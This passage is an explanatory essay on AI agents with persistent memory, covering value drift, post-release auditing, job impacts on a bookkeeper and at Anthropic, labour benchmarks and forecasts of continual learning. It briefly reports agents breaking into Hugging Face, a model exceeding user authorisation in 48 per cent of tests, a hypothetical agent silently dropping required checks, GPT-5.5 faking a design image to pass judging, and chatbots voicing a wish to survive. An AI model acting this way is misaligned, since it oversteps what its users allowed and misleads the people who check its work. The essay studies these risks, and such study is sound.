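Several of the failures in the survey can happen without an attacker. A stored password can keep working after its owner meant to withdraw access. An old summary can outweigh new evidence because it matches the search better. An agent can make a habit of a procedure that worked once and use it in cases where it no longer fits.

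Deleting the original note may not be enough, because the agent might already have used it in a summary, a payment schedule and a message to another agent. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works and found that researchers have studied how agents gather and retrieve information much more than how to correct it or undo its effects. They describe rollback, returning the system to an earlier state, as the rarest ability.

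When agents share a memory store, both good and bad lessons spread faster. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shared information on a common board.

### When lessons change priorities

An agent's goals can shift in practice even if nobody rewrites them and its weights stay the same. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals. The child may have cared about animals all along, but the new fact changed what they were willing to eat. Similarly, an agent trained to be helpful and honest towards people might conclude that some AI systems count as people, store that conclusion, and then apply the same values very differently.

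A bookkeeping agent could drift for more ordinary reasons. Over several months it might note that the owner gets annoyed when the books are closed late, that checking old unpaid bills takes two hours, and that she has never asked to see the result. Based on these notes, the agent might stop checking the old bills, although its instructions still ask for accurate books. A search for false notes wouldn't find the problem, because all the notes are true.

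The evidence that memory produces serious changes of this kind is weak. The 2025 essay relies on scattered reports, such as those of chatbots that began to say they were self-aware and wanted to survive, and describes these signals as noisy. It also notes that chatbots can make strange statements about their values in long conversations, even without lasting memory. An agent that reflected on its goals might become more consistent, which could make it safer or more dangerous depending on which values it kept.

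Researchers could study this without waiting for agents that can run a business. The essay proposes giving existing agents a simple form of memory in a simulated text world and watching how their beliefs change. A useful version would give copies with and without memory the same ethical or practical choice at intervals over hundreds of sessions. If only the copies with memory changed their answers, the researchers could remove notes one at a time to find which had caused the change.

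### Testing an agent that keeps changing

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, informed by the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what its user authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in its products, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own model, but the improvement is large and relevant to anyone who wants to leave an agent alone with a task.

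Lasting memory makes such results less informative over time. The developer tests a system (θ, s₀), where θ is the model's weights and s₀ is everything else it starts with. After a year, the wholesaler is using (θ, s₂₅₀), which includes notes from 250 working days. Another company has the same weights but different notes. A tester can't easily simulate a realistic year at each of thousands of companies before the model goes on sale.

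Testing would have to continue after release. With the customers' permission, an auditor could copy the notes of some agents, load them into isolated test systems and look for behaviour that the original model didn't show. If 1 per cent of customers' agents had developed a certain fault, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty agent. But the test might not trigger the fault, and auditors would need to repeat the audit as the notes changed. Customers might also refuse to share notes that contain their prices and their employees' details.

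An agent's memory is much easier to check and correct when it is kept in readable notes than when it is stored as changes to the weights. The underlying model stays the same, so an auditor can run it with and without the notes and attribute any consistent difference to them. The owner can restore an earlier copy of the file, or see what the agent believed when it made a mistake, which an agent without memory might be unable to reconstruct. Developers may have to give up some of these advantages if they find that learning in the weights works better.

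Readable notes can still be incomplete, and a year of them may be too long for anyone to read carefully. The owner could compare each week's file with the previous one and read only the changes, focusing on notes that affect payments. She would still have to check the ledger sometimes, because the note "freight reconciled" alone wouldn't show her an unmatched credit.

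## Whether doing the tasks amounts to filling the role

Suppose the wholesaler's agent can eventually close the books by Thursday without help and keep accurate notes. The owner may still need her bookkeeper, because the monthly close is only part of the bookkeeper's job.

The bookkeeper also handles exceptions, such as a haulier's bill that covers two companies' goods. She knows the haulier's clerk well enough to get a wrong invoice corrected the same afternoon. And she is responsible for the books, so she has to explain a figure when the tax office asks about it and may lose her job if she was careless.

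These parts of the role depend on each other. The bookkeeper knows that a customer is in trouble partly because she enters its payments and sees them arrive later each month. If an agent takes over the entries, she may stop noticing the delays and so get worse at deciding which customers to chase. Narayanan's argument about the work between tasks applies here, since nobody would have listed "noticing" as one of her duties.

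### Ten times faster at most of the job

Suppose 32 of the bookkeeper's 40 weekly hours go on tasks that she can do ten times faster with an agent, and the other eight hours stay as they are. Her output per hour rises by a factor of

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 1 / 0.28 ≈ 3.6

The 32 hours shrink to 3.2, so a week's work takes 11.2 hours. The eight hours that the agent can't speed up are now about 71 per cent of her working time.

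The gain is smaller if she has to check what the agent does. If checking takes a quarter of the time the tasks used to take, it adds eight hours. The week's work then takes 19.2 hours, and her output only doubles.

Persistent memory could make the gain larger by moving hours from the slow part of the job to the fast part. If the agent learns each supplier's habits and can therefore speed up four of the remaining eight hours, the factor becomes

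1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10) ≈ 5.3

Even a very good memory wouldn't remove the last few hours of a person's work if those hours are spent phoning the haulier and answering to the tax office.

Amodei made the optimistic version of this argument in May 2026, saying that when AI does 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", which makes them about ten times as productive. A month later, according to Fortune (2026), he said that significant, lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The same agent could lead to either outcome, because workers who produce ten times as much keep their jobs only if there is demand for the extra output.

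### When fewer people can do the work

The wholesaler has only one set of books, so it doesn't need a bookkeeper with time to keep 3.6 sets. She could spend her free 28.8 hours chasing unpaid bills, or the owner could cut her hours. The owner could also dismiss her and buy 11 hours a week from an outside accountancy practice. Her job would then disappear even though the agent can't do all of it, because the remaining work would become part of someone else's role.

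An accountancy practice is in a different position because lower fees might attract new clients. Let A be the factor by which output per bookkeeper rises, and suppose the practice cuts its fees to 1/A of their old level. Let ε measure how strongly clients respond, so that they order A^ε times as much work. The number of bookkeepers then changes from N to N′, where

N′ / N = A^ε / A = A^(ε − 1)

For a practice that starts with 100 bookkeepers, and with A = 3.57, this gives:

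| Response of clients (ε) | Work they order | Bookkeepers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 28 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times as much | 53 |
| 1 | 3.6 times as much | 100 |
| 1.5 | 6.7 times as much | 189 |

The table overstates how many bookkeepers the practice would need, because it leaves out every cost except wages. If half the fee pays for rent, software and the agent, the fee can fall only to 64 per cent of its old level. With ε = 1, clients then order about 1.6 times as much work, and the practice needs 44 bookkeepers.

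Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) describes the need for people as either a bottleneck that slows productivity gains or a "force multiplier" that keeps everyone employed. It can be both, since the eight slow hours limit the practice's gains from the agent and are also the reason it still employs people.

A practice can also reduce its headcount without dismissing anybody. If clients order twice as much work while output per bookkeeper rises by 3.6 times, the practice needs fewer bookkeepers and can stop replacing those who leave. The people who lose out are those it would have hired, and they are hard to find in statistics on layoffs or unemployment.

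### Selling a finished project to a client

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can complete whole pieces of paid work. It is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. The index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, and The Decoder reports that the projects were worth $144,000 in total. They cover 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

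For each project, the agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human judges compare the agent's work with what the paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the judges consider the agent's work at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index came out in October 2025. The current scores, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, are much higher:

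| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Fable 5 scored 16.1 per cent in early reports. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, said that American export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. The present figure matches 38 successes in 240 projects, so the evaluators have probably finished the rest.

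The rate rose sixfold in less than a year, but better models account for only part of the increase. The evaluators also gave the newer agents a stronger harness, in which a second agent reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. They added the reviewer because agents were too optimistic about their own output, the same weakness Greenblatt describes. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

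These budgets matter because the average project was worth $600. If every attempt used the full $150, each success would cost

$150 / 0.158 ≈ $950

including the failures, and someone would still have to look through all the work to find the good sixth. An agent could be cheaper on the kinds of project it usually completes, if the client knows which those are.

The Center tried to replace the human judges with an automated one. The automated judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted only 6.25 per cent, so at most about 35 per cent of the projects it accepted could have met the human judges' standard. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model could see that the actual design was crude.

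Agents' success rate on the index doesn't fall as projects get longer. Agents still can't do some work that takes a professional very little time, such as transcribing music, yet they finish some programming jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. A time horizon measured on software is therefore a poor guide to what agents can do in the rest of the economy, including the wholesaler's bookkeeping.

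### A high score on office documents

Agents do much better on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Graders compare an agent's document, spreadsheet or presentation with one that a professional made for the same task.

*GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional 70.9 per cent of the time. The highest figure in the benchmark's updated results is roughly 74 per cent. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran GDPval tasks on newer models and found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, while Claude Fable 5.1 needed 60. The number of turns affects how much the work costs, but it doesn't show how either model compares with a person.

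GPT-5.2 scored 70.9 per cent on GDPval but only 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. The projects on the index are usually larger than GDPval's tasks, and many involve 3D models or video, which language models handle badly. Each score depends on which tasks the designers chose, so neither is the share of work that AI can do.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both benchmarks to come with greater usefulness in practice. But they argue that even high scores would not imply that AI could automate whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. Before each task begins, someone has already found the client, agreed on what the client wants and gathered the files.

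Persistent memory would also help little on a test designed this way. An agent that had worked with the same architect for a year would gain almost nothing from that experience when every brief comes from a stranger. Memory therefore can't explain the rise in scores, and the scores may understate how much memory would help in an ordinary job.

Progress on single tasks also seems to be gradual. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how AI performed on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found little evidence of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks and much more evidence of broad, steady improvement. If that continues, the bookkeeper's eight slow hours will probably shrink a little at a time. She could still lose her job suddenly if the owner decides that the remaining work no longer justifies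 a salary.

### Work inside one organisation

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use the same tools as employees, and the staff judged the results by the standards they apply to each other. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

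The 65 per cent figure is an average over the requirements of each task, so it doesn't mean that the models finished 65 per cent of the tasks. A research plan that meets two thirds of its requirements might save a colleague some time, or take longer to fix than to write from scratch. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the successors of both leaders, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

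This is closer to a role than a freelance commission is, because the worker has to know the organisation. Better memory might well help a model that otherwise has to gather the same context again for every assignment, but the overall scores don't show whether a model lacked the context or had it and used it badly.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) separates two parts of a researcher's job unusually clearly. Researchers from Princeton University and elsewhere gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Each paper's authors then graded the agents' work.

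The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question. Since a researcher's role is to answer the question, the agents did not fill that role, even if they did most of the work as measured by hours spent on code and experiments.

Two papers are a very small sample. The authors also graded the work knowing their own answer, so they may have undervalued reasonable approaches that differed from theirs. Still, they are the people best able to notice when an experiment runs without errors but doesn't answer the research question.

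Poor memory might have contributed to the failures. The authors had probably thought about their questions for months and could remember which ideas had already failed, while the agents had six days. But the agents may instead have lacked the judgement to recognise a promising idea. The study didn't vary the agents' memory.

### Six agent hours for each human hour

The most detailed account of agents in a workplace comes from Anthropic, which makes them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's personnel records, data on AI use, measures of output, surveys and 17 interviews. Two of the four authors are economists at Anthropic.

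By August 2026, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour their human colleagues worked. In research teams the ratio was 19 to one, according to the Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The Russian news article *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) points out that these hours count the time agents spent computing or using tools. An hour spent on a useless search therefore counts as much as an hour spent fixing a serious bug.

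Output per employee also rose between December 2025 and May 2026. If agents make part of a job k times faster and output rises by a factor A, the earlier formula gives the share of the job they sped up:

s = (1 − 1/A) / (1 − 1/k)

The right-hand column below applies this to Anthropic's figures, with k = 10.

| Output per employee | Rise | Share of the job ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Code submissions per engineer | 5.1 times | 89% |
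| Contracts per legal employee | 3.1 times | 75% |
| Deals per salesperson | 1.7 times | 46% |
| Invoices per accounts payable employee | 1.4 times | 32% |

The shares are only as reliable as the measures of output. Someone who submits five times as much code hasn't necessarily produced five times as much working software, and sales also depend on how many customers want the product. But the last row is the most relevant to the wholesaler. The people who process invoices gained far less than the bookkeeper did in the example, even though their company has some of the best agents in the world and strong reasons to use them.

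The researchers also compared 192 engineers who started using coding agents with 74 who didn't during the same period. The adopters' code output rose sharply after they started using them. This is better evidence than a company-wide average because it follows the same people over time. But the engineers weren't randomly assigned to use agents, and those who adopted early may have had work that suited agents.

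People's time soon limited how much work the agents could do. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* adds that, in interactive sessions, Claude spends about 80 per cent of the time waiting for a person, and that the typical employee spends 20 per cent more time in meetings. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

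Some of this waiting might be due to poor memory, since an agent that remembered last week's answer wouldn't have to ask again. But an employee also has to read the output to decide whether to accept it, and better memory removes that work only if she comes to trust the agent more.

### Fewer juniors at a growing company

Between January 2025 and June 2026, juniors fell from 27 to 9 per cent of Anthropic's technical hires and from 21 to 14 per cent of its technical staff. Wilmers and colleagues add that in April roughly one in three managers in machine learning, and one in five in software engineering, said AI had led them to cut back their hiring.

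Anthropic tripled in size in a year and its technical hiring grew in absolute terms, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. The junior share of hires could therefore have fallen from 27 to 9 per cent without any fall in the number of juniors hired. For example, 27 juniors among 100 hires and then 27 among 300 would produce the same drop. The published shares show that Anthropic hired many more experienced people for each junior than before, but not whether it hired fewer juniors.

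Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, explains this preference by saying that experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and that Claude now does much of that work. In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, he says that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

Clark's explanation fits Patel's view of what models lack. Juniors mostly offer general knowledge and routine work, which a model without lasting memory can also supply. Senior staff have years of experience that nobody has written down. If agents could build up such experience themselves, the advantage of senior staff should start to shrink. Anthropic's data don't show that happening, since its managers increasingly look for judgement.

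Tasks have also moved between roles. Non-technical employees went from two coding-agent sessions a month in August 2025 to 90 a month by May 2026. One sales representative built a dashboard in three to four hours. The representative didn't replace an engineer, but an engineer might otherwise have built it. The company's administrative staff grew little as agents took over scheduling, email and the review of purchase requests, and the people in those jobs moved to coordination.

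A year earlier, 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers surveyed thought they could fully hand over at most 20 per cent of their tasks (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). Much has changed since, but it is hard to say why, because Anthropic released better models, improved their harnesses and added memory features while it was growing quickly and setting up new departments. Its records can't separate the effect of memory from the effects of the other changes.

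### Young workers elsewhere

In the wider economy, the clearest signs of change are among workers starting their careers. In a policy paper, Anthropic cites *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a 2025 Stanford study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, as evidence that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The study predates the memory features that companies added in 2026, so those features can't have started the trend.

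Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, looked for the same effect using survey data. They measured an occupation's exposure both by what a model could do in theory and by how people use Claude. They found no effect on unemployment in the most exposed occupations. Young workers were starting jobs in those occupations about 14 per cent less often, but the result was barely statistically significant. Some young workers may instead have stayed in their old jobs or changed careers, or the survey may have recorded their moves wrongly.

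Their data also show that a list of tasks is a poor basis for forecasting unemployment. In theory, language models could help with 90 per cent of tasks in office and administrative work and 94 per cent in computing and mathematics. If such exposure meant that jobs were about to disappear, the effect would be hard to miss. McCrory, drawing on 18 months of Anthropic's research, wrote in July 2026 that "we don't see significant impact" on the American labour market, where unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June.

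According to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, companies attributed more than 100,000 American job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. That is less than 0.1% of American jobs. Some companies may have cut jobs because of AI without saying so, and others may have blamed AI for cuts they made because business was bad. Naming AI as the cause also doesn't show which of its abilities made the difference.

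The pattern among young workers suggests a way to look for the effect of memory. A model that retains nothing between sessions mainly substitutes for workers with little experience. If memory began to matter, workers in their forties who are in jobs exposed to AI and have long service at one firm should start to fare worse than similar workers in less exposed jobs. So far, the evidence of decline is mostly about people in their early twenties.

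### Substitution and augmentation

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said at Yale University on 12 November 2026 that AI may quickly substitute for workers in tasks with clear guardrails and predictable outcomes. He said it is more likely to augment workers, making them more productive, in tasks that need judgement, management, coordination, relationships or creativity. Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market* reports that he sees early signs of substitution among younger, less experienced workers.

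Every day the bookkeeper does some tasks that are open to substitution, such as matching the ledger to the bank statement, and others that aren't, such as persuading the haulier to wait for payment. Barr's distinction helps predict which tasks will take less of her time, but whether she keeps her job also depends on how many hours are left and what her employer can do with them.

Memory could also move some tasks across Barr's line. Deciding whether a late-paying customer deserves more credit takes judgement partly because few people know the customer's history. Ten years of that history in an agent's notes might make the outcome quite predictable. The notes would help much less when a customer pays on time because he likes the bookkeeper.

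Barr urged people to prepare for "serious short-term disruptions" in the labour market, without predicting them. Infobae's *Un gobernador de la Reserva Federal pidió prepararse para graves trastornos* (2026) notes that he was speaking for himself and thinks AI has displaced relatively few workers so far. He also said that labour's share of national income had fallen to a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. It had been between 60 and 65 per cent from the end of the Second World War until 2001. AI can't explain most of the decline, which began two decades before companies sold language models, though the fall was especially steep in the last year.

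Barr's argument depends heavily on how fast the change happens. Bookkeepers can retire or retrain if agents take over a twentieth of a job each year, but the same total change could leave thousands of people looking for the same few jobs if many firms reorganise within a year of each other.

### Agents as a permanent part of the firm

Some people, including Patel, expect agents with memory to become a lasting part of how a firm runs. Patel compares switching models to firing an employee who knows the business. Anthropic comes closest to this. Agents there write code, read email and review purchase requests, and it is hard to imagine the company working without them.

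But payroll software is also a lasting part of many firms' operations, and people don't think of it as filling a role. A company can depend heavily on a system, and find it expensive to replace, while people still make the decisions and are accountable for them. Notes covering years of supplier history would increase that dependence even if the agent never got better at bookkeeping.

The companies that gain from the idea also produce much of the evidence. Anthropic sells Claude and was preparing to offer its shares to the public when it published the study of its staff. OpenAI sells competing agents, and Upwork, a marketplace, earns its money from freelance work. In November 2026 the two companies reported in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. That result is reassuring for both companies, but it may be true, since clients who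 start using AI could well need more help at first. However, a rise in AI-related projects doesn't show what happened to total freelance work.

Anthropic's study at least includes findings that don't help the company sell agents, such as how long agents wait for people and how much of the week it would take to read their output. It also warns that job protections "will not benefit those not hired to begin with", as quoted in Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%*.

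A customer can test how much an agent's memory helps without relying on the sellers. The wholesaler's owner could have the agent close April's books twice on copies of the ledger, once with its notes and once with an empty folder. If the bookkeeper has to make the same corrections both times, the agent may still be very useful software, but she would lose little if the notes from its months at the company were deleted.

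## The forecasts and what each one rests on

Forecasters have to guess how well agents will learn several years from now, and their dates for lasting memory range from 2026 to the mid-2030s.

Patel gave his dates in his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast and explained unusually precisely what each one meant. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a reply. *AI 2027* is an April 2025 scenario that follows AI month by month as it comes to automate its own development. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made one forecast alone and another with his colleague Bricken.

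Anthropic also has an official forecast. In March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can take on work lasting days or weeks, as a smart employee would. Greenblatt examined the forecast in late 2025 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

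| Who | When stated | What would happen | By when | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI does a small firm's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent manager could in a week | 2028 (even odds) | Own use of models; four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 2032 (even odds) | Own use of models; pace of past research |
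| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same | End of 2028 (50%) | Faster research once AI does it |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents overcome several weaknesses, including the lack of continual learning | About a decade | Daily use of agents; long experience in the field |
| Douglas and Bricken | By June 2025 | An agent does a person's taxes on request | End of 2026 | Work inside Anthropic |
| Douglas | December 2025 | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | 2026 | Work inside Anthropic |
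| Amodei | July or August 2025 | Continual learning turns out easier than it looks | No date | Unpublished evidence |
| Mowshowitz | February 2026 | Skills and context turn out to be good enough | Clear within 2026 | Use of the tools; frequent new models |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | The leading company updates its model's weights every day | Early 2027 | Scenario |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Work inside the company |

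(Sources differ on when Amodei spoke. Transformer gives August.)

The forecasts describe different events, so averaging their dates would make little sense. Karpathy's estimate of a decade also includes time to fix agents' limited intelligence and their trouble using computers. Mowshowitz's forecast requires only notes that work well enough, while Patel's requires an AI video editor that knows his channel after six months as well as a human editor would.

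### Why Patel and Kokotajlo are years apart

Kokotajlo agreed with much of Patel's essay. He expected AI to outperform the best human programmers by early 2028, which he thought roughly matched Patel's tax milestone. He wrote that their only serious disagreement was over learning on the job.

Patel assumed that research would continue at its ordinary pace. OpenAI had released GPT-1 about seven years earlier, and he thought another seven might be enough to find a way for models to learn on the job. Kokotajlo expected the same research to take much less time, because he argued that research speeds up once AI can do the programming. An idea that one might expect in 2032 would then arrive before the end of 2028.

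A rough calculation shows how much faster. Suppose the problem needs seven years of research at the pace of 2025. By March 2028, researchers would have done 2.75 of those years. To finish by the end of December, they would have to do the other 4.25 in ten months:

4.25 / (10/12) ≈ 5.1

Research on this problem would have to go about five times as fast as in 2025, or less if the speed-up started before 2028.

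Patel also expects the chance of AGI in any given year to drop sharply after about 2030. Companies have been increasing the computing power they use for training more than fourfold each year, and he thinks limits on chips, electricity and money will end this by then. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms. If the speed-up doesn't come this decade, the date could slip by much more than four years.

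Kokotajlo's argument depends on automated researchers not needing to learn on the job themselves. A human researcher spends months finding out which ideas fail on her particular project. If an AI system has to do the same, the argument is circular, because learning on the job would have to come before the speed-up that is supposed to produce it.

Greenblatt's median for dramatic change was also around 2032, but he expected companies to fully automate AI research before any model learned at work as efficiently as the best people. This is plausible for the many experiments that produce a numerical result within hours, since an agent without much experience can try a thousand of them. It is less plausible for choosing which problem to work on.

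*AI 2027* avoids the circle in another way, by making the change gradual. In Kokotajlo's summary, the company fine-tunes its model every week, and eventually every day, on more and more data from real work. He called this a "janky" solution that is replaced by better ones in mid-2027. A model that learns in this crude way could help speed up the research that leads to the better methods.

### How fast AI is already speeding up research

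The best evidence on Kokotajlo's premise is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and they wouldn't be surprised if the improvement were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

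The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic calculates from many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and according to Infobae, it attributes about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI. So if the pace has doubled, without AI it would be about 1.2 times the old pace.

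METR says that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025 and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models. Progress can therefore speed up because somebody found a better way to train models, so acceleration alone is weak evidence that AI is automating research.

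Applying METR's range to the seven-year illustration gives these dates. By October 2026 about 5.7 years of research at the old pace would remain.

| Pace from October 2026 | Learning on the job arrives |
|---|---|
| Same as in 2025 | June 2032 |
| 1.3 times as fast | February 2031 |
| Twice as fast | August 2029 |
| Three times as fast | August 2028 |

A steady doubling would close most of the gap between Patel's and Kokotajlo's forecasts, even if research never got any faster. This is a point in Kokotajlo's favour that neither man could have known in June 2025.

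But the table assumes that research on memory speeds up as much as benchmark scores have. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure about broader ones. Learning a job is a very broad task, and it is also slow to test. Unless researchers find a shorter test that predicts the result, it takes six months to find out whether an agent improves over six months at a company, however quickly other agents can write the code.

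The pace could increase further. METR found no sign that algorithms, computing or data would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation starts from Anthropic's own ratings of who leads each piece of work, so a small bias in them could move the dates considerably.

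Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defined near-full automation on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25 per cent of its pace. She gave that a 10 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2026.

Weaker evidence suggests much larger productivity gains. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speedup isn't the same as the whole company's. Kwa (2026), also at METR, used Anthropic's report that staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024 to calculate that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. This assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before.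 Some of his colleagues disagree.

Forecasters can easily mean different things by "acceleration", so an earlier study, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), tried to define it in terms of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. METR asked for the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018. That would be three times the earlier pace, sustained for two years. Anthropic's figure of 1.9 covers one year and uses a different measure, so it doesn't settle whether a threefold acceleration will happen.

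Outsiders can't check much of METR's work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make checking harder but says the redacted details could show other companies how to develop AI faster. He also says many of METR's conclusions match his own.

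### Extending the time-horizon trend

Forecasters who extended METR's time-horizon trend have recently been too cautious. In late 2025, Greenblatt wrote that the trend pointed to a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached both by May. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and by early March she thought that was clearly too low.

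The measurements were becoming less precise. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the newest estimate, for Claude Opus 4.6. She relied partly on the simpler fact that the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time.

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of companies' computing budgets. While that share is small, a company can increase its spending on reinforcement learning much faster than its total budget, but not for long.

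Tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 3.6 months, and threefold growth means one every 7.6 months. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, the trend reaches longer tasks at these dates:

| Length of task for a person | Tenfold a year | Threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | October 2026 | March 2027 |
| One working month (167 hours) | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |

Patel's tax job would take a manager a week. This method implies that an agent can already complete a job that long half the time, or will be able to by March, well before his date of 2028. But doing a small firm's taxes means finding receipts on a dozen websites, emailing people and waiting when they don't reply, and METR's tasks don't include any of that waiting.

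Some of Cotra's other forecasts are about messier work. She gave an 80 per cent chance that by the end of 2026 AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, food and cake, and a 20 per cent chance that it could organise a wedding with 100 guests. She also gave an 80 per cent chance of AI solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad.

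In August she scored them in Planned Obsolescence (2026). Several systems had got full marks at the Olympiad. It was unclear whether an agent could organise the party, and she called the wedding prediction "very clearly far from falsified", meaning that no agent was close to organising one. She thought agents' lack of reliability and judgement would be the biggest problem on a project that size. A guest list and a folder of caterers' quotes fit easily in a notes file, so a lack of storage probably isn't the main obstacle.

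This is a reason to distrust forecasts that draw conclusions about jobs directly from time horizons. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected in 2025 to people treating METR's trend as confirmation that AI would replace most workers within five years. It argued that the study offered little evidence on that question and, if anything, counted against the most aggressive forecasts.

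### Insiders, users and scenarios

Amodei said in 2025 that "we have some evidence" that continual learning is not as hard as it seems, but he didn't publish that evidence. After Douglas made his forecast for 2026, some people online wondered whether Anthropic's researchers knew something that others didn't.

Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration METR found shows up clearly only when the data include unreleased models, so someone following public releases could reasonably have seen no change since the jump at Mythos Preview. Greenblatt, who is outside the companies but follows them closely, had expected research to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026.

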